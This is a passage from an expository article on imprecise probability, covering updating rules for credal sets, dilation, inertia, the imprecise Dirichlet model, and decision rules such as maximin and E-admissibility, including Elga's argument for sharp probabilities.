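$$\underline{E}\big(1_B (f - \mu)\big) = 0.$$

The gamble in brackets is the called-off bet described earlier. Under a distribution *p*, its expectation is *p*(*B*)(*E*ₚ(*f* | *B*) − μ), so its lowest expectation over the set is zero exactly when μ is the smallest conditional expectation.

The agent's prices after learning *B* are therefore prices she had already accepted for deals that depended on *B*, which protects her from a sure loss on deals made before and after she learns it. Gong and Meng (2017) note in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that Walley and others consider this the only coherent updating rule for that reason. The order in which evidence arrives also doesn't affect the result, because it doesn't affect how any single distribution in the set is updated.

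### Rules that discard distributions

*Maximum-likelihood updating* keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability and conditions them on it. A *threshold rule* is less strict and keeps every distribution that gave the evidence at least some fraction of that highest probability, such as 80%.

The three-prisoners problem shows how the answers differ. Adam, Bill and Carl are awaiting execution, and a random draw has selected one of them for release. Adam asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard, who knows the result and never lies, names Bill. If Carl is going free, the guard had to name Bill. If Adam is going free, the guard could have named either Bill or Carl, and nobody knows his preference. Let δ be the probability that he names Bill in that case.

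The guard names Bill with probability (1 + δ)/3, and Adam's probability of going free becomes δ/(1 + δ), the same formula as for the two children. The generalized Bayes rule allows every δ, so the bounds are 0 and 1/2. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only δ = 1, the value that makes the guard's answer most probable, and gives 1/2. With a threshold of 80%, δ must be at least 0.6, so the bounds are 0.375 and 0.5.

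*Dempster's rule* updates a belief function by cutting each set that has mass down to the part consistent with the evidence. It discards any set with no such part and rescales the remaining masses. In terms of plausibility,

$$\mathrm{Pl}(A \mid B) = \frac{\mathrm{Pl}(A \cap B)}{\mathrm{Pl}(B)}.$$

Here each prisoner's release has mass 1/3. The mass for Adam's release is on a set of two outcomes, since the guard could name Bill or Carl, and the rule reduces this set to "Adam goes free and the guard names Bill". Bill's release is inconsistent with the evidence. This leaves equal masses for Adam's release and Carl's, so Adam's probability of release is 1/2.

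Dempster's rule agrees with maximum-likelihood updating here because a single distribution maximizes the probabilities of both *A* ∩ *B* and *B*. The full set of distributions consistent with a belief function always contains such a distribution, so the two rules agree whenever the agent applies maximum likelihood to that full set. Some other credal sets do not contain one.

Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the opposite treatment, the *geometric rule*, which keeps only the masses on sets that lie entirely inside the evidence. The rule drops the mass on Adam's two-outcome set, which does not lie entirely inside the evidence, so his probability falls to 0.

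| Rule | Values of δ it uses | Adam's probability of going free |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Threshold at 80% | 0.6 to 1 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1/2 |
| Dempster's | 1, in effect | 1/2 |
| Geometric | 0, in effect | 0 |

The main objection to Dempster's rule is that it can lead to a sure loss. Adam's initial probability of going free is 1/3, and by symmetry the rule would also raise it to 1/2 if the guard named Carl. So Adam would sell for 0.35 a ticket that pays 1 if he goes free, then buy it back for 0.45 after the guard's answer, losing 0.10 whichever name he hears. The geometric rule leads to a sure loss in the other direction, because Adam's probability falls to 0 after either answer.

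Gong and Meng trace these losses to assumptions that cannot both be true. If the guard names Bill, Dempster's rule assumes that he was certain to name Bill, and if he names Carl, it assumes that he was certain to name Carl. Maximum-likelihood updating makes the same assumptions, and so does a threshold rule in this example if the threshold is above 75%.

Maximum-likelihood updating can also depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a coin has a fixed chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and it lands heads and then tails. An agent who updates after each toss keeps only 0.6 after heads, so she still has only 0.6 after tails. If tails had come first, she would have ended with 0.4. If she updates on both tosses at once, she keeps only 0.5. Threshold rules have a milder form of this problem. She can avoid it by updating the original set on all the evidence each time she makes a new observation,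 but then she cannot rely on the updated set alone for later updates. Dempster's rule for belief functions does not depend on order.

A threshold rule also requires a choice of threshold, which directly affects the width of the bounds. The generalized Bayes rule avoids both the sure loss and the arbitrary choice, but its bounds are wide. Gong and Meng prove that, where all three rules apply, its interval always contains those given by Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. The generalized Bayes rule also combines incompatible assumptions. Adam's lower bound of 0 requires δ = 0 if the guard names Bill and δ = 1 if he names Carl, so no single guard could reduce Adam's chance of survival to 0 after both answers.

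Wide bounds may still be enough for a decision. In the Monty Hall problem, which has the same structure, the contestant's probability of winning by switching is exactly 2/3 before the host opens a door. After he opens a particular door, it is 1/(1 + δ), which could be anything from 1/2 to 1, so she has no reason to keep her first door.

### Dilation

The generalized Bayes rule can make an agent less certain no matter which outcome she learns. Suppose she independently tosses a fair penny and a dime whose chance of heads, *b*, could be anything from 0 to 1. She sees neither coin, but someone tells her whether they landed the same way.

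The coins both land heads with probability *b*/2 and both land tails with probability (1 − *b*)/2, so they agree with probability 1/2 whatever *b* is. Bayes's rule then gives

$$P(\text{penny heads} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{b/2}{1/2} = b, \qquad P(\text{penny heads} \mid \text{disagree}) = 1 - b.$$

Since *b* can be anything from 0 to 1, either answer widens the penny's probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the interval [0, 1]. *Dilation* occurs when the bounds on an event's probability widen like this whatever the result of the observation. Every distribution in the set gave "agree" the same probability, so maximum-likelihood and threshold updating keep the whole set and produce the same interval.

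Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman worked out conditions for dilation in 1993. One is that the credal set must contain a distribution under which the event and the evidence are independent. In the example this is the distribution with *b* = 1/2. If the agent knew instead that *b* was between 0.6 and 0.9, "agree" would move the penny's probability to [0.6, 0.9] and "disagree" would move it to [0.1, 0.4]. The probability would be less precise in both cases, but she would know whether the evidence raised or lowered it, and neither interval would contain the original 1/2.

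Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, summarize the other known conditions. Dilation is certain if every possible result counts against the event under some distribution that gives the event its lowest probability, and in favour of the event under some distribution that gives it its highest. The penny example meets this condition because every distribution gives heads probability 1/2, and either answer counts in favour of heads under some distributions and against heads under others.

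Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler claimed a necessary and sufficient test for dilation. It applies only to the distributions that give the event close to its lowest or highest probability after the evidence. A set passes if the evidence lowers the event's probability under those at the low end and raises it under those at the high end. Nielsen and Stewart refute the claim with a set in which the event's probability ranges from 1/4 to 5/8 beforehand, and from 3/11 to 5/6 after one of two possible results. The set passes the test but does not dilate, because the lower bound rises slightly. The distribution that gives the lowest probability after the evidence is not the one that gave the lowest before.

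Critics regard dilation as a defect. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that it conflicts with the familiar result that, with a single distribution, free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose a user of maximin can pay 0.45 for a bet that pays 1 if the penny lands heads. Before she hears anything, her lower expectation is a gain of 0.05. After either answer it is a loss of 0.45, so she would refuse a bet she had planned to accept, and she might pay not to hear the answer.

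The philosopher Roger White adds an argument from *reflection*, the principle that your present belief should match what you expect to believe later. The agent knows that her probability for heads will be [0, 1] whatever she hears, so it seems her probability should already be [0, 1].

A defender can reply that the two answers lead to different sets of distributions, even though the intervals match. The distribution that gives heads probability 0.9 after "agree" gives it 0.1 after "disagree", and the average is 1/2. Every distribution in the set therefore satisfies reflection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, the interval for heads is only a summary of the agent's belief, and it leaves out the difference between the two sets.

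Dilation also has a more direct defence. After "agree", the penny shows heads exactly when the dime does, so the agent must have the same bounds for both coins. If the penny stayed at 1/2, the dime would have to move from [0, 1] to 1/2. The same would happen after "disagree", so she would gain exact knowledge about the dime merely by asking a question whose answer she could ignore. Gong and Meng call this opposite effect *contraction*, and it seems at least as strange as dilation.

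The example of two patients in a clinical trial makes dilation look ordinary. One patient, chosen at random, will get treatment I and the other will get treatment II. By symmetry, each has probability 1/2 of improving more than the other. Once the agent learns who got which treatment, that symmetry is gone, and if she knows nothing about the treatments, she has no basis for saying who will do better. Her initial 1/2 came from the random assignment, not from any knowledge of medicine.

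The second reading is a more convincing account of what the agent knows. The objection about free information remains, but it concerns choice and depends on ranking the bet by its lower expectation. Gong and Meng also observe that whether dilation is troubling depends on what the bounds mean. Evidence that is certain to widen the bounds seems to defeat the purpose of inference if they approximate a true probability, but if they are buying and selling prices, wider bounds only mean that the agent declines more bets.

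An apparent choice between updating rules is sometimes a choice about how to interpret a message. Gong and Meng discuss an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman, in which a boxer fights a wrestler and someone tosses a fair coin. The agent knows nothing about the fighters or about any link between the fight and the coin. A witness then reports that the boxer won if and only if the coin landed heads. The generalized Bayes rule assigns the interval [0, 1] to both the boxer winning and the coin landing heads, while Dempster's rule assigns exactly 1/2 to each.

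If the witness saw both results and noticed that they matched, the wide interval is reasonable. But the witness may mean that the coin decides the fight, in which case the boxer's chance of winning is 1/2. The agent has then learned how the world works, and "the coin decides against the boxer" is not simply the other result the witness could have observed. Glenn Shafer argued that conditioning needs a *protocol*, a description of what the agent could have learned as well as what she did learn. In the prisoner example, Adam cannot work out what to infer from the answer "Bill" without knowing how the guard chooses a name.

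Dilation can also come from ordinary missing data. In Gong and Meng's hypothetical election poll, 40% of people give both their preferred candidate and their party, spread evenly over the four combinations. Another 20% give only a candidate and 20% give only a party, with each group split evenly between the two options, and the remaining 20% give neither. Support for each candidate is between 0.30 and 0.70. Conditioning on either party, the generalized Bayes rule widens this interval to about 0.17 to 0.83 and Dempster's rule widens it to about 0.29 to 0.71, while the geometric rule narrows it to 0.33 to 0.67. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) found that in certain models dilation persists as the sample grows.

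### Inertia

An agent who starts with vacuous belief faces a different difficulty. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and she has no idea which. Ten heads in a row are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as probable under the first hypothesis. If her initial probability for the first hypothesis is π, her new one is

$$\frac{9^{10}\pi}{9^{10}\pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

The updated probability is close to 1 for most values of π. But it is only about 1/2 when π is one in 3.5 billion, and it stays near 0 when π is much smaller. The updated probability still ranges from 0 to 1 as π does, so the agent's bounds remain 0 and 1, which is called *inertia*.

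An unknown bias that can take any value has the same effect. The set of all distributions over the bias includes one that puts all its probability on 0.001 and another that puts it all on 0.999, and no run of tosses changes either. Since the set also includes distributions concentrated on values as close to 0 and 1 as one likes, the bounds on the probability of heads on the next toss are 0 and 1 after any finite run. The bounds from the beta distributions described earlier failed to narrow for the same reason.

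Gong and Meng prove that, for a broad class of models, neither the generalized Bayes rule nor the geometric rule can narrow vacuous bounds on an event after evidence with positive lower probability. Walley accepted this result. He considered vacuous belief a trivial model that nobody should expect to be useful in practice, and recommended starting with a nearly vacuous model instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another remedy, inspired by Wilson and Cattaneo, which removes distributions that gave the evidence an extremely small probability. This lets a vacuous agent learn, but with the strict version, maximum-likelihood updating, the agent learns far too quickly. After one toss that lands heads, the agent keeps only a bias of 1 and is certain that the coin will always land heads. A threshold of 10% gives a more sensible range of 0.1 to 1.

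### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's own remedy, the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, keeps the generalized Bayes rule but changes the starting set. It extends his model for the coin to any finite number of outcomes, just as the Dirichlet distribution generalizes the beta distribution. A Dirichlet distribution has parameters $st_1, \dots, st_m$, where the positive numbers $t_i$ add up to one and give the initial probability of each outcome. The model fixes *s* and allows every choice of the $t_i$.

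If an outcome has occurred *k* times in *n* trials, a Dirichlet distribution gives it probability $(k + st_i)/(n + s)$ on the next trial. Letting $t_i$ range from 0 to 1 gives the bounds

$$\frac{k}{n+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

With *s* = 2, seven successes in ten trials give lower and upper probabilities of 7/12 and 9/12, or about 0.58 and 0.75. The table compares these with the probabilities of an agent who starts from vacuous belief about the bias.

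| Starting set | Updating rule | Next toss heads, after one head | Next toss heads, after 7 heads in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | Generalized Bayes | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Vacuous | Maximum likelihood | 1 | 0.70 |
| Vacuous | Threshold at 10% | 0.10 to 1 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, *s* = 2 | Generalized Bayes | 0.33 to 1 | 0.58 to 0.75 |

The model can learn because the agent, though ignorant about the outcomes, starts with assumptions about their underlying chances, as *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains. These assumptions are stronger than they may look. With *s* = 2, her lower probability that the first two tosses will match is 2/3. Someone who knew the coin was fair would say 1/2, so the model excludes an opinion many people would find natural before any data are observed. A larger *s* lowers this bound towards 1/2.

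The width of the bounds is *s*/(*n* + *s*), so it takes *s* observations to halve the initial width. One can think of *s* as the number of imaginary earlier trials whose results the agent does not know. With *s* = 1 instead of 2, seven successes in ten give bounds of 7/11 and 8/11, or about 0.64 and 0.73. These lie inside the bounds for *s* = 2, and a larger *s* always gives more cautious bounds.

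An advantage of the imprecise Dirichlet model is that its answers do not depend on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. Suppose seven of ten marbles drawn from a bag are red. A uniform prior gives red probability 8/12 on the next draw if she distinguishes only red from other colours, but 8/20 if she distinguishes ten colours. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives 7/12 to 9/12 in both cases. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) calls this requirement the embedding principle.

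The usual choice of *s* = 2 can work poorly when the agent has some prior information. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) applies a version with tighter initial bounds to events that make several components fail together, and finds that its probabilities change too fast when one kind of failure has not yet occurred. Suppose an engineer initially gives a rare kind of failure probability 0.01, and then sees 38 failures of other kinds. With *s* = 2, her probability falls to 0.02/40 = 0.0005, a twentieth of what it was. But if 0.01 were correct, she would have about a 68% chance of seeing no such failure in 38 cases, so the data give little reason for so large a change.

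Letting *s* vary within a range can help because the bounds then also respond to conflict between the data and the initial belief. Suppose the agent starts with probability exactly 1/2 for heads and lets *s* range from 2 to 8. Five heads in ten tosses leave her at exactly 1/2, while ten heads in ten give her bounds of about 0.78 and 0.92. The bounds are wider apart after ten heads because *s* determines how fast she learns from the data, and this makes more difference when the data are further from her initial belief.

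The bounds also assume that the agent observes the outcomes without error. Suppose an instrument misreports each toss with probability 0.01. The model contains distributions that put almost all their weight on a bias toward heads very close to 1. Seeing the coin land tails would count decisively against them, but a report of tails could be an error. For any finite set of reports, some of these distributions have so little weight on other biases that they still make heads almost certain, and other distributions in the model still make tails almost certain. The bounds on the next toss therefore return to 0 and 1, even with a very reliable instrument.

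*Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) extends Walley's approach beyond a fixed list of outcomes. The bounds also start vacuous and narrow with data, but the modeller still has to choose a parameter.

### Evidence with lower probability zero

The formula for the generalized Bayes rule cannot be applied if some distribution in the set gives the evidence probability zero. Suppose a machine can toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. An agent knows that the probability of a toss on any given day is at most 1/2 and may be zero. Today she learns that the machine has tossed the coin.

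The cautious rule described earlier gives heads the interval [0, 1]. If we instead drop the distributions under which the machine never tosses the coin, heads has probability exactly 0.7. In terms of bets, the equation that defined μ now holds for every price up to 0.7, and dropping those distributions is equivalent to choosing the highest of these prices.

The answer 0.7 is clearly the sensible one here, and an agent who stores a set of desirable gambles can keep it as a separate opinion. Gelman's boxer example shows that dropping distributions does not always help as much. The witness's report has lower probability zero, because the agent cannot exclude a link that makes the coin and the fight disagree every time. Dropping the distributions that give the report probability zero still leaves [0, 1] for both events. The geometric rule gives no answer because it would divide by zero, while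 Dempster's rule needs only a positive upper probability.

Dropping distributions can also make the result very sensitive to small changes in the initial belief. Suppose the agent is slightly less sure about the machine and says only that the probability of "tossed and heads" is within 0.001 of 0.7 times the probability of "tossed". If the probability of "tossed" is 0.001, a tossed coin could then land heads always or never. She keeps these distributions because they give the evidence positive probability, so her bounds on heads jump from exactly 0.7 to [0, 1]. The same would happen if she were certain that the machine tosses the coin with probability at least 0.001, so evidence can have this effect even when its lower probability is above zero.

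## Choosing and planning with a set of distributions

An agent with a single distribution can rank any options by expected value. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected values, and the ranges may overlap. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or take a fixed payment.

| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest regret |
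|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 10 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed payment | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

### Five decision rules

Under maximin she takes the fixed payment, because 4.5 is the highest of the three lower expectations. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares this to a game against nature, in which an opponent picks the distribution that is worst for her.

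*Minimax regret* is the rule of picking the option whose largest regret across the set of distributions is smallest. An option's regret under a distribution is the expected value she gives up by not taking the best option under that distribution. If heads has probability 0.8, for instance, the fixed payment has a regret of 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. Under this rule, she picks the bet on heads.

*E-admissibility*, Levi's rule, permits every option that is best under at least one distribution. The bet on heads is best if the probability of heads is at least 0.5, and the bet on tails is best if that probability is at most 0.5. The better bet is always worth at least 5, so the fixed payment is never best. E-admissibility therefore excludes only the fixed payment, which is the option maximin selects.

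*Maximality* excludes an option only if a single alternative is better under every distribution. It does not exclude the fixed payment, because the bet on heads is worse at 0.4 and the bet on tails is worse at 0.8. All three options are therefore maximal.

*Interval dominance* excludes an option only if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. It also permits all three options here, but it is weaker than maximality. Suppose a fourth bet pays 11 on heads and loses 5 on tails. The ordinary bet on heads is better under every distribution, by at least 0.2, so the fourth bet isn't maximal. But its upper expectation is 7.8, so interval dominance permits it.

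Maximin and minimax regret always select at least one option from a finite list, and usually only one, even if the agent is completely ignorant. The other three rules can leave several, but, as Troffaes points out, shrinking the credal set can remove options from their selection but never add any. If our agent learns that heads has probability at least 0.6, all five rules select the bet on heads. A user of maximin then switches to an option she had previously rejected.

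The fixed payment illustrates one respect in which Troffaes prefers E-admissibility to maximality. If the agent picks one of the two bets at random with equal probability, her expected payoff is 5 under every distribution, which is more than the fixed 4.5. When she can randomize, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the two can differ if the set of distributions is not closed, but credal sets are closed by definition.

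Interval dominance is still useful as a quick filter. With ten options, it requires ten lower and ten upper expectations, while checking maximality requires 90 pairwise comparisons. Any option it excludes would also fail the stricter tests.

### The axioms behind maximin

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler derived maximin from conditions on preference, giving it a basis beyond mere pessimism. Their agent ranks acts, each of which gives her a lottery with known chances in every state of the world. She can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive and continuous. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, she ranks it at least as high.

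The remaining conditions concern mixtures, where a random device with known chances decides which of two acts she gets. In expected utility theory, mixing two acts with the same third act never changes which is better. Ellsberg's subjects violate this. They prefer a bet on red to a bet on green. But if a fair coin decides whether either bet is replaced with a bet on blue, they are in effect choosing between a 50% chance of a bet on "red or blue" and a 50% chance of a bet on "green or blue", and they prefer the chance of a bet on "green or blue". Gilboa and Schmeidler require the ranking to stay the same only if the third act is equally good in every state.

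Under the added condition of *uncertainty aversion*, a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. For example, someone who uses maximin values the bets on green and blue at 0 each, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a probability of winning of exactly 1/3.

These conditions hold if and only if the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. That set is unique if she strictly prefers at least one act to another. A defender of incomplete belief might reject the requirement to rank any two acts. Someone who is undecided about the tennis match between two unknown players doesn't satisfy it, so maximin allows incomplete belief but not incomplete preference.

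### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule of this kind is acceptable, because rational choice requires sharp probabilities. Suppose an agent's probability for some proposition *H* is between 0.1 and 0.8. Someone offers her bet A, which loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 otherwise. As soon as she has decided whether to take it, he offers her bet B, which wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 otherwise. She knows all this in advance, cares only about money and learns nothing about *H* between the offers.

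| Bets she accepts | Gain if *H* is true | Gain if *H* is false | Range of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −10 | 15 | −5 to 12.5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a sharp probability accepts A if it is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so she always accepts at least one. With the wide interval, each bet taken alone might be good or bad, and many decision rules permit refusing it. She may then refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would do this.

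He also considers rules that forbid refusing both bets. An agent could evaluate bets at the midpoint of her interval, 0.45, and so value a ticket that pays $100 if *H* is true at exactly $45. But if her evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 0.45, it seems too thin to justify that price. Alternatively, her interval might narrow whenever she acts, so that refusing A leaves her with probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 and she then accepts B. But then someone who decides to wear a rain poncho must become more confident of rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

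### Replies to Elga

Suppose the agent can look ahead and applies maximin to her total gain. If she has accepted A, adding B raises her lower expectation from −5 to 5, so she knows she would accept B. If she has refused A, B alone has a lower expectation of −7.5, so she would refuse it and end with nothing. She therefore accepts A and then B.

Elga originally listed maximin among the rules his argument refutes. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), responding to Seidenfeld and to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, he conceded that maximin escapes the argument. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga has not shown that his principle of sequential choice favours sharp beliefs. The drawback of relying on maximin is that a forward-looking user of the rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, as in the earlier example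 of the penny.

Under E-admissibility, an agent who looks ahead may still refuse both bets. She may refuse A because she intends to take B alone, which is best if *H* has probability above 0.6. When B is offered, she must choose between B and nothing. Since B has a negative expected gain if *H* has probability below 0.4, she may refuse B too.

She could instead choose between whole plans at the start. No rule then permits the plan of refusing both, because accepting both leaves her $5 better off whatever the distribution. But planning to refuse A and accept B helps only if she carries out the plan. Defenders of *resolute choice*, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, hold that a rational agent should sometimes stick to a plan even when it doesn't particularly serve her desires at the time, because people who keep their plans do better overall.

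Elga answers with the case of Sally, who also cares only about money. In one situation she is offered B after refusing A, and in another she is offered B without ever having been offered A. Her beliefs are the same in both situations, and so are the monetary consequences of accepting or refusing B. He concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in only one of them. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

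He makes the same objection to the view that each refusal is permissible on its own but the two together are not. This view also gives Sally little guidance when she faces B, because it implies that refusing would be rational as a single act but would complete an irrational sequence.

The objection seems weaker against resolute choice under E-admissibility than Elga suggests. Sally's beliefs already permit her to accept B, so the plan never requires her to do something she considers wrong. It only settles a choice that her beliefs leave open, and an agent who makes a habit of settling such choices by her plans will never forgo the certain $5. But Sally must accept that her past can matter to what she should do now, even though she cares only about money.

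Levi accepted that both refusals may be rational. In his view, requiring an agent to choose by the same distribution on both occasions makes her judgments too rigid over time. Without that requirement, though, she may knowingly give up $5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that sequences of choices cause difficulties whenever an agent has values she can't rank against each other. If Elga's argument worked, a parallel argument would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong.

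### When news reverses a plan

Elga's agent learns nothing between her choices. When an agent does learn something, maximin can lead to a more direct conflict. Suppose an agent must choose between a bet on "green or blue" and one on "red or blue" in Ellsberg's urn. After the draw, but before the bets pay out, someone will tell her whether the ball is blue. The table gives the lower expectation of each bet, using the generalized Bayes rule.

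| Bet | Before any news | After "not blue" | After "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green or blue | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Red or blue | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Before the news, she prefers the bet on "green or blue". If she then learns that the ball is not blue, that bet wins only if the ball is green, and there may be no green balls, so she would rather have the other bet. If she learns that the ball is blue, both bets win. The news can therefore only make her regret her original choice or leave her indifferent.

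This violates *dynamic consistency*, the property that a plan judged best in advance is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. If she expects to choose after the news, she foresees ending up with "red or blue", which is worth only 1/3 to her now. She would therefore give up as much as 1/3 to choose now and not hear the news.

The reversal happens because the worst case changes. If the urn has no green balls, a bet on "green or blue" is certain to lose after "not blue", but "not blue" has a probability of only 1/3. The other 2/3 of the time, the ball is blue and the bet wins. Conditioning each distribution on "not blue" removes these wins, which had compensated for the loss.

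*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) uses Ellsberg's choices to show what the agent must give up. She bets on either red or green in a draw from our urn. In the first version of the game, a blue ball pays nothing whichever bet she makes, and in the second it always pays 1. Ellsberg's subjects choose red in the first version and green in the second. Once she learns that the ball is not blue, the two versions offer the same bets.

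So if she follows Ellsberg's pattern and keeps to her plans, she must choose differently in the two versions because of a payment she now knows she won't receive. To ignore that payment, she has to abandon either the pattern or her plans. The update rule of infra-Bayesianism, discussed later, lets the payment affect her choice. Hill (2020) argues that there is no real conflict, because the standard treatments formalize dynamic consistency wrongly and a better formalization is compatible with departures from expected utility.

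### Rectangularity

Another solution is to change the credal set. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) assume that the agent's preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions after any news, that she ignores payoffs in states the news rules out, and that every possible event has positive probability under each distribution in her set. They prove that her preferences are then dynamically consistent if and only if she updates by the generalized Bayes rule and her set is *rectangular*.

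Suppose the news will be either *F* or its opposite *F*′. The set is rectangular if, for any three distributions *m*, *p* and *q* in it, it also contains

$$m(F)\,p(\cdot \mid F) + m(F')\,q(\cdot \mid F').$$

This distribution takes the probability of the news from *m*, the beliefs after *F* from *p*, and the beliefs after *F*′ from *q*. If the set contains only one distribution, *m*, *p* and *q* are all the same and the formula gives that distribution back. A set with more than one distribution has to include every such combination.

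A rectangular set lets the agent work backwards. She finds an option's lower expectation after each possible piece of news, then takes the lower expectation of those values:

$$\underline{E}(f) = \underline{E}\big(\underline{E}(f \mid \text{news})\big).$$

The urn's credal set fails this test. "Green or blue" is worth 1 after "blue" and 0 after "not blue", and blue has lower probability 0, so working backwards gives 0 instead of 2/3. Making the set rectangular adds two corners to the original line segment, which becomes a quadrilateral. (The urn includes distributions that give some colours probability zero, which Epstein and Schneider's theorem excludes, but the calculation still works because "not blue" always has positive probability.)

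| Corner | Red | Green | Blue | "Green or blue" wins | "Red or blue" wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: no blue balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Original: no green balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Added | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Added | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 7/9 |

The added corner where red is certain combines properties of two different urns. The certainty that the ball is not blue comes from the urn without blue balls, and the certainty that a ball is red if it is not blue comes from the urn without green balls. No urn with thirty red balls out of ninety could have both properties. The other added corner combines the same two urns the other way round.

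With the larger set, "green or blue" has lower expectation 0 before the news and "red or blue" has 1/3. The agent now prefers "red or blue" both before the news and after "not blue", so she keeps to her plan. But she no longer makes Ellsberg's choice, and her set no longer reflects the only proportion she knew, since it allows red any probability from 1/9 to 1. Epstein and Schneider work through a similar urn and acknowledge this drawback.

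They argue that rectangular sets are more natural in many economic models. Suppose a price goes up or down by one unit each day, and an investor's probability for a rise is always between 0.4 and 0.6, regardless of past changes. These daily bounds determine a unique rectangular set for the whole future, as would any other bounds on the next step. They also distinguish the distributions an agent considers possible from the set that represents her preferences, which may also reflect reasoning backwards. This distinction makes the added corners in the urn example less absurd, but it means the enlarged set no longer describes only her beliefs.

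Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. If she will learn whether the ball is red, rather than whether it is blue, the urn's original credal set is already rectangular. Red has probability exactly 1/3, and if the ball isn't red, any split between green and blue is possible. So she can't make her set rectangular without knowing the order in which she will learn things.

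The convex powerset monad chains steps in this rectangular way, so it can lose the tighter bounds that come from naming the unknowns. For a penny and a dime whose chances of heads are between 0.4 and 0.6, naming the two biases separately gave bounds of 0.48 and 0.52 on the probability that the coins match. Once the agent sees the penny, the bounds become 0.4 and 0.6 however it landed. An agent using maximin would therefore pay 0.45 for a bet that pays 1 on a match before seeing the penny, but not after. Chaining the coins with the monad gives bounds of 0.4 and 0.6 from the start, which prevents this reversal but loses the information that the dime's bias is the same however the penny lands.

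Robust control, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted to economics, avoids rectangular sets by requiring consistency over time only for the plan the agent chooses. As Epstein and Schneider describe it, she chooses a plan at the start and finds the distribution that is worst for it. After each piece of news, she keeps only the distributions that are no further from a reference model than that worst case now is. She then has no reason to abandon her plan, but her ranking of other plans may still reverse. Her updated beliefs also depend on which plan she chose.

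Consistency also constrains decision rules other than maximin. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) study agents who evaluate streams of consumption by working backwards. They show that, under a standard monotonicity condition, such an agent's aversion to ambiguity must be constant, which means roughly that it doesn't change when all her prospects improve by the same amount of utility. They also derive a generalized form of rectangularity.

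### Acting on a best guess

Elga's argument has recently come up in a dispute about how to do good under deep uncertainty. Suppose a donor compares two projects whose long-run effects are very hard to foresee. If each project does more good than the other under some distributions in her set, E-admissibility and maximality permit both. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends this kind of indeterminate belief against always acting on a single best-guess distribution. According to a related argument, based on possibilities that people are unaware of, impartial altruism does not justify preferring any action to any other.

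Vasco Grilo, who posted a summary of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, is not persuaded by the argument from unawareness because it relies on unsharp probabilities, which he rejects for Elga's reasons. But a donor with unsharp probabilities can still avoid refusing both of Elga's bets, either by using maximin with foresight or by keeping to a plan.

Sharp probabilities would also do less to justify a choice than they seem to. Elga allows that a body of evidence may permit several probability distributions, as long as each is sharp. In the coin example, someone whose best guess for heads is 0.49 should bet on tails, and someone with the same evidence whose best guess is 0.51 should bet on heads. Neither can show that the other is mistaken. If two donors disagree in this way, sharpness gives each a reason to act on her own probabilities, but not an impartial justification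 that the other must accept.

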